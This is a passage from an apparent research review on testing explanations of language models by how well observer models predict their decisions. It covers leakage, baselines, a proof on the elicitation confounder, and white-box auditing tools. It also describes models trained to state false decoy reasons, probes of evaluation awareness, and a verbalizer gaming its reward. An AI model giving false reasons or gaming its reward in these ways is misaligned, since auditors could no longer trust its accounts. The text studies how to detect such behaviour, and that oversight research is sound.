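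Language models are cheap enough to use as observers in very large tests. Mayne and colleagues collected more than 120,000 pairs of predictions from each of three observers. The uplift from explanations depended heavily on the observer. Averaged over the target models, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, by 11.9 points, from 65.0% to 76.9%. They raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model from Google, by 4.8 points, from 79.4% to 84.2%. These figures give NSGs of about 0.34 and 0.23, so normalising narrows the gap between the two observers but does not close it.

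Explanations also made the weaker observer, Qwen3-32B, less likely to predict a change when the target model's answer stayed the same. The observer made this error in 39% of such cases without explanations and 20% with them. Some of its uplift may therefore have come from being reminded of the original answer, rather than from anything specific in the explanation.

Hong and Roth also found a larger average uplift for their weaker observer, at roughly 31 points against 15 for the stronger one. Their observers could say they had no basis for a guess, which probably explains why accuracy without explanations was sometimes as low as 41% on yes-or-no questions. If refusals count as errors, an explanation can raise the score just by making the observer more willing to guess. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones, so the choice of observer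 can even determine whether an explanation appears useful or harmful.

Comparisons between target models are more reliable than the size of any one score. Mayne and colleagues' five observers ranked the 18 target models in a similar order (agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). Averaging over several observers is therefore sensible, but it does not correct a weakness they all share. For example, Poché and colleagues show that observers can solve the task themselves and ignore the explanation.

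A researcher can also train a small model to act as the observer, a method that *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) calls SimEvals. The researcher trains the small model on the information that study participants would see, together with the correct responses, and measures its accuracy on new cases. If the small model can't learn anything useful from an explanation, people probably can't either, so the researcher can drop that explanation before paying for a study.

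In one task, observers predicted whether raising a particular input feature would raise the target model's output. The explanations came from LIME and SHAP, which both score features, and from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Twenty people used each type of explanation after practising on 15 examples.

| Explanation | Stand-in, 16 examples | Stand-in, 1,000 examples | People |
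|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |

The stand-in correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that helped people, but it was far more accurate than they were. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

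A trained stand-in measures how much information an explanation contains, which may differ from what a reader would take from it. If an explanation always pointed in the wrong direction, people would follow it and make mistakes, but a stand-in trained on the correct responses would learn to reverse it and score perfectly.

A stand-in can also predict correctly because the explanation gives the answer away. When SimEvals tested forward simulation, the stand-in received an explanation of the case it had to predict, whereas the students in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. The sum of LIME's weights may nearly reveal the decision, which may be why the stand-in reached 100% accuracy with LIME. Chen and colleagues say they test written explanations on new questions because an explanation of the original answer may simply state it.

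*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses trained stand-ins to compare explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. This work first appeared as a conference paper in 2025. The target models were BERT and BART, two older and smaller language models, and each stand-in had the same architecture as its target. One stand-in learned to reproduce the target's decisions from the input alone, and others learned to do so from the input with highlights. Sun calls the difference in their F1 scores "unified simulatability". F1 combines recall with the share of predictions that are right. Sun gave every type of explanation the same number of distinct words so that longer explanations wouldn't score higher just by showing more text. Pairs of phrases did best in 9 of 12 comparisons, with an uplift of up to 7.9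 points.

The choice of which words to highlight can carry information about the answer, although Sun argues that highlights cannot leak it because, unlike written explanations, they contain only words from the input. If a method tended to highlight negative words whenever the target model decided against a claim, a trained stand-in could learn to infer the decision from the highlights.

### The observer may read but not run

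In all of these tests, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the observer works only from the text it is given and has no access to the target model. If it could run the target model on the counterfactual, it could copy the answer and do equally well with or without the explanation, so even an excellent explanation would show no uplift.

The observer's accuracy would then show only how consistently the target model answers the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by sampling many answers to each counterfactual and scoring an imaginary observer that always predicted the model's most common answer. Its NSG would be 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.78 for Qwen3-32B. The scores are below 1 because the models sometimes give a different answer when asked again.

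The test still requires experiments, because someone has to run the counterfactuals to find out which predictions were right. Karvonen and colleagues had an investigating agent run experiments, but their observers saw only the transcript, with or without the explanation. A researcher could also show observers the results of experiments on other inputs, as long as they had those results both when predicting with the explanation and when predicting without it. The test would then measure what the explanation adds to those results.

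A copy of the target model can get around the restriction without any tools by answering the counterfactual itself and offering that answer as its prediction, which is almost the same as running the target. In Mayne and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were both targets and observers, although each was only one of five observers. When the researchers compared models' own explanations with those written by other models, they excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. For a test of prediction, it is safer to exclude the target model's family as well.

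## What should the score be compared with?

An explanation with the same score can look useful or useless, depending on the baseline. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment with planted rules, observers saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, observers with the best white-box tool were right 79.4% of the time. That is better than always guessing the more common answer, which would have scored about 48%, and better than observers with only the ten decisions, who scored 73.0%. But observers with the model's own stated reasons and no tool scored 81.8%, so an auditor could have asked the model instead of using the tool.

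### Five baselines, from weakest to strongest

| Baseline | What the observer has | What an improvement over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | The target model's most common answer | The observer knows something about individual cases |
| Input only | The new input, but nothing about the target model | The observer has learned something about the target model, beyond how to do the task |
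| Transcript only | Also some of the target model's inputs and outputs | The explanation adds something to the model's visible behaviour |
| Transcript and elicitation | Also whatever prompting can get out of the target model, such as its stated reasons | The explanation adds something that asking would not have revealed |
| Outsider's explanation | The transcript, with an explanation that someone else wrote from the same evidence | The explanation contains something that a capable reader did not work out from that evidence |

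Scores usually rise as the observer gets more evidence, but not always. When Zhong and colleagues trained models to give false reasons, observers that read those reasons scored 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% for observers that saw only the decisions. In that case, a tool should have to beat the higher of the two scores.

The baseline also has to use the same amount of evidence as the tool, because extra examples can provide some of the same benefit. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each tool on the same ten inputs whose outputs the baseline observer had already seen. When the models gave no reasons, the best tool beat the transcript-only baseline by about ten points with three examples, but by less than five with ten.

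The outsider's explanation is the most demanding comparison because observers don't notice everything in a transcript. Suppose a model has refused every loan to applicants under 25, and the observer overlooks the pattern. An explanation that mentions age will improve the observer's predictions, even if its writer knew only the transcript. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the explanation came from the model's internals or from any special knowledge the model has of itself. Researchers can check for this by having a different model explain the same decisions, as Mayne and colleagues did.

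### The elicitation confounder

Crediting a white-box tool with something that the auditor could have found by prompting is what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add once the observer has the transcript and the model's own account. The proof uses these terms:

- D = the transcript
- V = the explanation that prompting elicits from the target model
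- W = the white-box tool's output
- X = a new input, and Y = the target model's answer to it, either 0 or 1
- A(D, V) = the highest accuracy that any observer could achieve from D, V and X
- A(D, V, W) = the same, when the observer also has W
- I = the conditional mutual information, which is how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X

The result is:

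0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I)

Zhong and colleagues prove it in five steps. Let p be the probability that the answer is 1 given D, V and X, and let q be that probability after the observer has also seen W.

1. An observer can ignore W, so having it cannot lower the best possible accuracy. The gain is therefore at least zero.
2. The best strategy is to guess the more probable answer. Without W, this is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. With W, it is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|.
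3. The gain is the average of |q − ½| − |p − ½|, which cannot be more than the average of |q − p|. In other words, the tool cannot improve accuracy by more than it shifts the probabilities.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the shift: |q − p| ≤ √(½ × KL). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities with W differ from those without it.
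5. The average of KL over all cases is I. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the square roots cannot exceed the square root of the average, so the average shift is at most √(½ × I).

Suppose a tool adds 0.01 nats of information about the model's answers. A nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats, so the tool adds roughly 1.4% as much information as a coin toss. This can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If the best possible accuracy was 75% without the tool, it is at most about 82% with it. A tool that adds no information cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

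The actual gain may be much smaller than the limit. If the observer starts at 50% on every case and the tool moves the probability to either 57% or 43%, the tool provides about 0.01 nats of information and accuracy rises by the full 7 points. If the observer instead starts at 90% and the tool moves the probability to either 95% or 85%, the tool provides about 0.014 nats. The limit is then 8.5 points, but the actual gain is zero because the observer's best guess never changes. A tool can therefore give an observer information about a model's decisions without improving accuracy. A measure that uses probabilities, such as AUROC, may still detect the difference.

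The proposition applies only to the best possible observer. A real observer may miss a pattern in the transcript, so a tool that draws attention to it may improve that observer's score even when I is zero. Researchers also usually can't measure I for a real model. In practice, the result is useful for designing tests, because it shows why the transcript and the elicited explanation should stay the same while the tool changes, and why a tool has less to add when the model's own account is informative.

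### Describing activations and reading the input

Some white-box tools use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe the target model's activations in words. The verbalizer might recover the target model's input from the activations and then answer using facts learned in its own training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could explain the success of two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token (a word or part of a word) into the verbalizer, which gets no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations for the whole input.

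The tests came from earlier work on these methods. They asked for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, which is a different task from predicting a model's decisions but needs the same kind of baseline. Li and colleagues gave the input text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, which had no access to the target model's activations. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

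| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the input-only baseline on average. Patchscopes did badly even though it had one attempt at each question for every layer of the verbalizer, and any correct attempt counted. LIT beat the baseline in some categories. With Llama 3, it scored 0.84 on athletes' sports, against the baseline's 0.76, but it did worse on the countries that foods come from, at 0.45 against 0.58.

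Li and colleagues then tested whether the input could be recovered from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct text from Llama 3's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. This also averaged 0.64 when they used activations for the whole input, and it matched Patchscopes in about half of the categories when they used a single activation. So a verbalizer could do as well as LIT by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, although this does not prove that LIT works that way.

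To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people, giving each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the people's names. LIT identified the country 72% of the time, compared with 36% from the input alone. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were all made up, both methods scored zero on every attribute, though the target model had learned the facts.

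They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up facts but not the target model. A faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained those facts, but LIT gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Each attribute had only about ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. The failures on invented people may also be partly because the facts were hard for any method to extract. In a related test, a simple classifier trained directly on the target model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

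Work on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, faces the same problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases text near the activation without reading anything deeper. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to discourage this by changing the training questions. A language model splits the target model's reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations.

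There is also evidence that these tools sometimes do more than recover the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that they could recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the input text did not contain this information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a clean control using three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three processed the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done just by recovering the text.

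These successes answer the input-only objection, but the tools may still fail against stronger baselines. A model that keeps hinting at a word may reveal it to anyone who reads enough hints. Li and colleagues' results also come only from models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs that the verbalizer and the target model would answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, that suggests it is reading the target's knowledge.

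### Explanations that give away the answer

Written explanations often give away the target model's answer, a problem known as leakage. For example, if a model choosing between "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, an observer can pick the answer without considering the question.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a way to allow for it. They trained a small language model, T5, as the observer and had it predict each answer three times, from the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Each case then gets a score:

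- 1 if the observer is right with the input and explanation but wrong with the input alone
- −1 if it is wrong with both together but right with the input alone
- 0 if the explanation makes no difference

LAS₁ is the average score for leaking explanations and LAS₀ is the average for the others. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score is:

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The ordinary uplift is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is ½ × (30 − 10) = 10 points.

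The adjustment can change which explanations look best. This table shows results for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In the row for human explanations, the observer was predicting the human answer.

| Source of explanation | Observer's accuracy | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Humans | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |

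The observer was most accurate with explanations from the model that answered first, but those explanations had an LAS close to zero. In a separate exercise, crowdworkers' ratings depended more on whether explanations revealed the answer than on whether they improved predictions. Leakage may therefore be one reason ratings are a poor guide to an explanation's usefulness.

A good explanation often makes the answer obvious, so Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. By T5's estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on these questions and about 97% of the time on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 97% rate makes LAS unstable, because the remaining 3% of explanations determine half of the score. To check T5's results, three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 cases. Their labels for which explanations leaked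 correlated fairly well with T5's, at 0.53, but their scores for whether each explanation helped correlated at only 0.29.

The formula also removes only part of the effect of leakage. If the observer is right 70% of the time from the input alone, explanations that only state the answer could produce a LAS₁ of up to 30 points. It is safer to withhold explanations of the cases the observer has to predict, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, but explanations of other cases can still leak some information about the answers.

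### Observers that solve the task themselves

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this safer design to test explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's activations labelled with lists of words. The target models sorted texts into classes, such as the occupation a biography describes. The observer, GPT-4o-mini, first read a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each class. In most versions, it also studied examples of the target model's decisions. It then predicted the model's decisions on new texts without seeing any explanation of them. Each version with explanations had a matching baseline without them.

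When the observer could see the real names of the classes, explanations made no clear difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the observer was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped.

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues revisited both results with four newer observers and two more kinds of explanation, word scores and written rationales. They chose the test cases so that the target model was wrong on half of them. An observer that always answered correctly would therefore agree with the target model 50% of the time. But on several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the target model's mistakes, even if they matched all of its correct answers. Choosing cases that the target model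 gets wrong makes it harder for observers to score well by solving the task, but they can still score well without an explanation because they often make the same mistakes as the target model.

On film reviews, the observers' answers had little to do with the target model's decisions. Observers given only the class names classified more than 90% of the reviews correctly, but agreed with the target model on only about half. Across all the datasets, concept explanations raised the scores of three observers by around one to three points, while written rationales did not reliably help any of the three. The fourth observer, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation, though not always significantly.

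The quality of the concepts also seemed to matter little. When the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against a person being a dentist. Observers averaged 71.2% with both methods. Telling observers to reproduce the target model's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

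Hiding the class names stops observers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can still reveal them. If it links Class_0 to scalpels and operations, the observer can infer that Class_0 means "surgeon" and classify the texts itself. To measure this effect, Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which the "concept" for each class was simply the class name, which contains no information about how the target model makes its decisions. This baseline still scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder, and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the observer already knew the class names, the baseline raised the score by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Disguising the names within the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words can also identify a class.

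The explanations may have contained little that the observers didn't already know, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge, so these findings do not mean that observers never use explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where observers had more to learn about the target model. The observers were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so more capable observers might make better use of the same explanations.

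An observer's ability to solve the task is less of a problem for uplift than for raw scores, because it contributes to the score both with and without the explanation. But a capable observer still has less room to improve, which makes good and bad explanations hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues recommend choosing new or difficult tasks, including extra cases that the target model gets wrong, and using several observers with separate results for each. They also recommend repeating runs enough to get stable estimates, reporting effect sizes as well as significance, and including a baseline that detects leakage.

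### Which baselines a test needs

Every test of an explanation should include the transcript-only baseline, with the same observer, cases and example decisions. It should also include the input-only score, because that shows how much of the observer's accuracy comes from solving the task. The majority guess is worth adding because it takes almost no effort to calculate.

The other comparisons depend on what the researcher wants to claim. To show that access to internals is worthwhile, a white-box tool has to beat prompting that was developed with as much effort as the tool. For a verbalizer, the test should include facts or habits that the target model has and the verbalizer lacks. To show that a model has privileged information about itself, its explanation has to beat an outsider's explanation based on the same transcript.

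Leakage needs its own control, which should contain only the suspected giveaway. If the explanation covers the case being predicted, the control states just the answer. If the test hides the class names, the control lists which name belongs to which label. If observers predict as well with the control as with the explanation, the test has not shown that the rest of the explanation helps.

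## Do tools that read a model's internals improve prediction?

In one recent test, tools that read a model's internals improved predictions by a few percentage points, but only when they measured how much each part of the input affected the decision. That test, by Zhong and colleagues, used small models with planted rules. Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviours that nobody had planted, using tools that describe activations, and found no improvement. The studies differ in both tools and behaviours, so it is not clear which difference matters more.

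### What the tools report

Gradient attribution estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the output. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues applied this to models that answer yes or no. If Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and eₜ is the embedding of token t, then:

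score of token t = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

The bars stand for the overall size of the gradient. The score for a fact, such as a car's price, is the sum of the scores of the tokens that state it.

Relevance patching, or RelP, makes a similar calculation but uses different rules for passing the scores back through the network. One of Zhong and colleagues' models had learned to recommend a car if it was used. For a used white BMW, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85. It also gave the price 6.82, although the model's learned rule doesn't use price, so the scores for a single car can mislead. Observers therefore saw the scores for ten cars, along with the average scores.

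A network processes text in layers and normally converts only the last layer's activation into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which words score highest partway through. For the BMW, "yes" already scored highest about halfway through the network. This reveals the answer early but doesn't show why the model reaches it.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features in training. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the features get their labels only later, by inspection. Some labels have no obvious connection with the task. For the BMW, one of the features that most affected the answer was labeled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". Circuit tracing links features into a graph that runs from the input to the output, with numbers for how strongly each feature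 promotes or suppresses the next. These graphs are so large that Zhong and colleagues cut theirs to about 200,000 tokens so that the observer could read them.

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model, trained further to answer questions about activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asked an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers asked about activations from three depths in the network, and put the two options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the last one.

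A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a useful description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) points out that the verbalizer could also earn the reward by repeating the text that produced the activation.

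### An early test with no improvement

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), the first large automated comparison, found that explanations made little difference to prediction. It used yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to safety, including power seeking, sycophancy, harmful requests and hiring decisions. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers so that an observer could not score well just by working out the truth.

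Each question came from a template, a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. The training questions used only some of the phrases, and the test questions combined these in new ways and added new ones. An observer would therefore struggle if it had only noticed which phrases went with which answers, but might do better if it understood the model's reasons. Mills and colleagues also chose the templates on which a simple statistical model had generalised worst.

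The target models were Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The observer, GPT-4, received the ten training questions most similar to the test question, along with the target model's probability of answering yes to each. It estimated that probability for the test question. In the versions with explanations, it also received an explanation for each of the ten, but not for the test question.

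Two of the four kinds of explanation used the model's internals. One listed the 25 words that received the most attention in the model's last layer. The other listed the 25 words with the highest scores from integrated gradients, a version of gradient attribution that adds up gradients at several steps between a neutral input and the real one. The remaining two kinds were the model's own stated reasons and a counterfactual, a similar question that had received a clearly different answer.

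The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. Lower is better.

| Prediction method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with stated reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
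| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved prediction, though some made a difference on individual topics. Counterfactuals reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15, and Vicuna's stated reasons increased the error on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

GPT-4 might have been unable to use explanations, so Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of which phrases mattered cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Explanations also made no clear overall difference to ten people who made predictions on five of the topics, although attention and stated reasons seemed to help them with hiring decisions. The null result is therefore fairly convincing for these explanations and these models, both of which are now very old. It is weaker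 evidence about gradients in general, because a list of 25 words leaves out most of what the method calculates.

### Models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues tested white-box tools on a much easier problem, in which each decision depended on one to four clearly stated facts. They wrote scenarios about buying a car, choosing a film and breaking a safety policy. Every case had ten facts, five of them numbers and five with two possible values, such as new or used.

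The rules were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests. A rule of depth one used a single fact, while a rule of depth four used four facts and had 15 branching points, each of which could have its own threshold. For each scenario, depth and type of explanation, Zhong and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each on a different random rule, for a total of 720 models. They trained each model on 100,000 examples and discarded any that followed its rule less than 95% of the time.

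A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to give a reason from a decoy rule that used entirely different facts. The researchers got the reasons by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

The observer worked in two stages. GPT-5.1 first read ten of the target model's decisions, with or without a tool's output for the same ten cases, and wrote a rule to explain the decisions. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other cases. The instructions were the same for every tool, so differences in accuracy should come from the tools' output. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage, with the target models grouped in columns by the reasons they had learned to give.

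| Given to the observer with the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's elicited reasons | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| RelP | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

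Compared with the ten decisions alone, RelP improved prediction by 4.7 points when the models gave no reasons, 3.7 points when the reasons were false, and 6.4 points when they were true. Asking the model helped more than RelP when the reasons were true. Gradient attribution added about three points in every condition. Results for the logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing ranged from 2.3 points below the ten decisions alone to half a point above.

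Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that is a harder baseline for RelP to beat. It generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and had them vote on each new case, using no internals and no language model. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without reasons, 76.3% for those with true reasons and 78.5% for those with false ones, so RelP's lead over it was only 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points. The program had an unfair advantage, because it was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree with at most four levels. But its accuracy shows that GPT-5.1 did not extract all the information in the ten decisions. Some of RelP's benefit may therefore have come from helping an imperfect observer, and Zhong and colleagues' limit on the best possible observer does not rule this out.

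How much RelP helped depended on the depth of the rule. These are the accuracies for models that gave no reasons:

| Depth of rule | Ten decisions only | With RelP | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 |

Rules of depth one were so easy that there was little room to improve. With the deepest rules, RelP still helped GPT-5.1 identify the right facts. Its F1 score for naming them rose by 22.7 points, from 34.0% to 56.7%, compared with 6.1 points for rules of depth one. But an observer who knows that price and mileage matter still needs the thresholds to predict a decision, and ten examples are too few to determine up to 15 thresholds. Accuracy therefore understates what RelP revealed about deep rules, though an auditor who needed to predict the model would still have been wrong about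 40% of the time.

RelP's lead was largest with three examples and shrank as Zhong and colleagues raised the number to 50, although the tools' ranking stayed similar. Internals seem most useful here when an auditor can see very few of the model's decisions, which is unusual for someone who also has access to its weights.

### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

A tool can show that a fact is in the input without showing whether the model uses it. To distinguish the two, Zhong and colleagues calculated, for 80 of the car-buying models, how much importance each tool gave to each of the five facts that have two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which fact was scored, on its value, and on whether the model's rule used it.

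| Tool | Which fact it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Whether the fact was in the rule explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, nearly half came from which fact it was, and the rule made almost no difference. The problem was clearest for sparse autoencoders. When Zhong and colleagues selected the features most distinctive of the input, the labels mentioned a car's condition about 110 times per case if the rule ignored it and 123 times if the rule used it. They never mentioned colour, even when the rule depended on it. An observer reading these labels would learn that the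 text discussed a car's condition, which was already obvious from reading it.

Using gradients to choose the features did not solve this. The labels of the chosen features hardly ever mentioned any of the ten facts, so they did not convey whatever the gradients had picked out.

The other tools might also have failed because they were used poorly. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the observer and its tools. The agent tried 78 versions, including ones with sparse autoencoder features and attention weights, and discarded more than 45 attempts. The best version reached 82.7% on the car models, against 80.7% for RelP, mainly through better instructions and presentation. The agent found no new source of information. But the search started from gradients, so it was not an equally thorough attempt to make each tool work.

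Fine-tuning could also have put the sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because they had learned their features from the original Gemma model. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, to keep the models closer to the original, did not help the sparse autoencoder, but this was tested only in the car scenario, on rules of up to three facts.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviours with real causes that no one had chosen in advance. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts with prompts taken mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags anything unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often it happens. An agent that also uses Claude Opus 4.6 then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15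 ways and collects 30 new answers to each version. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

Each experiment can become a question for an observer. The observer reads the transcript, how often the behaviour occurs and a description of the edit, then gives the probability that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the cases in between, where chance variation among the 30 answers might have decided the result.

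For Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function, the new parameter names lowered the error rate by 83 percentage points, so the answer for that edit is yes. When the agent showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, the error rate was 93%, compared with 87% originally, so the answer for that edit would be no. Questions like this are difficult because the agent tested only edits that seemed likely to matter.

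Karvonen and colleagues kept only questions where the cause was concrete, the edit changed only one thing and the result replicated. This left 1,294 of 4,433 questions for Gemma-3-27B. They also tested a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B.

One observer had only the transcript. Each of the others also had one tool, which it could call up to five times before answering. With the activation oracle, the observer chose a passage and asked a question about its activations. With the NLA or the sparse autoencoder, the observer chose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned a description of each token's activation, and the sparse autoencoder returned the labels of each token's 15 most active features. The observers could not alter the prompt or the activations.

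The table shows the AUROC for Gemma with three different language models as observers.

| Observer | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Every observer predicted at least slightly worse with each tool than with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. There was therefore no need for a more demanding baseline, such as asking Gemma for its reasons.

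Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to overturn this result. With Opus 4.8 as the observer, they varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the observer the NLA's description of every token, so that it could not miss anything by choosing the wrong tokens. None of these changes helped, nor did restoring the questions they had filtered out.

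They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched on. With only the transcript, the observer reached an AUROC of 0.87, probably because the visible reasoning made the model easier to predict. The tools still did not improve the observer's predictions, even on questions where it had been unsure.

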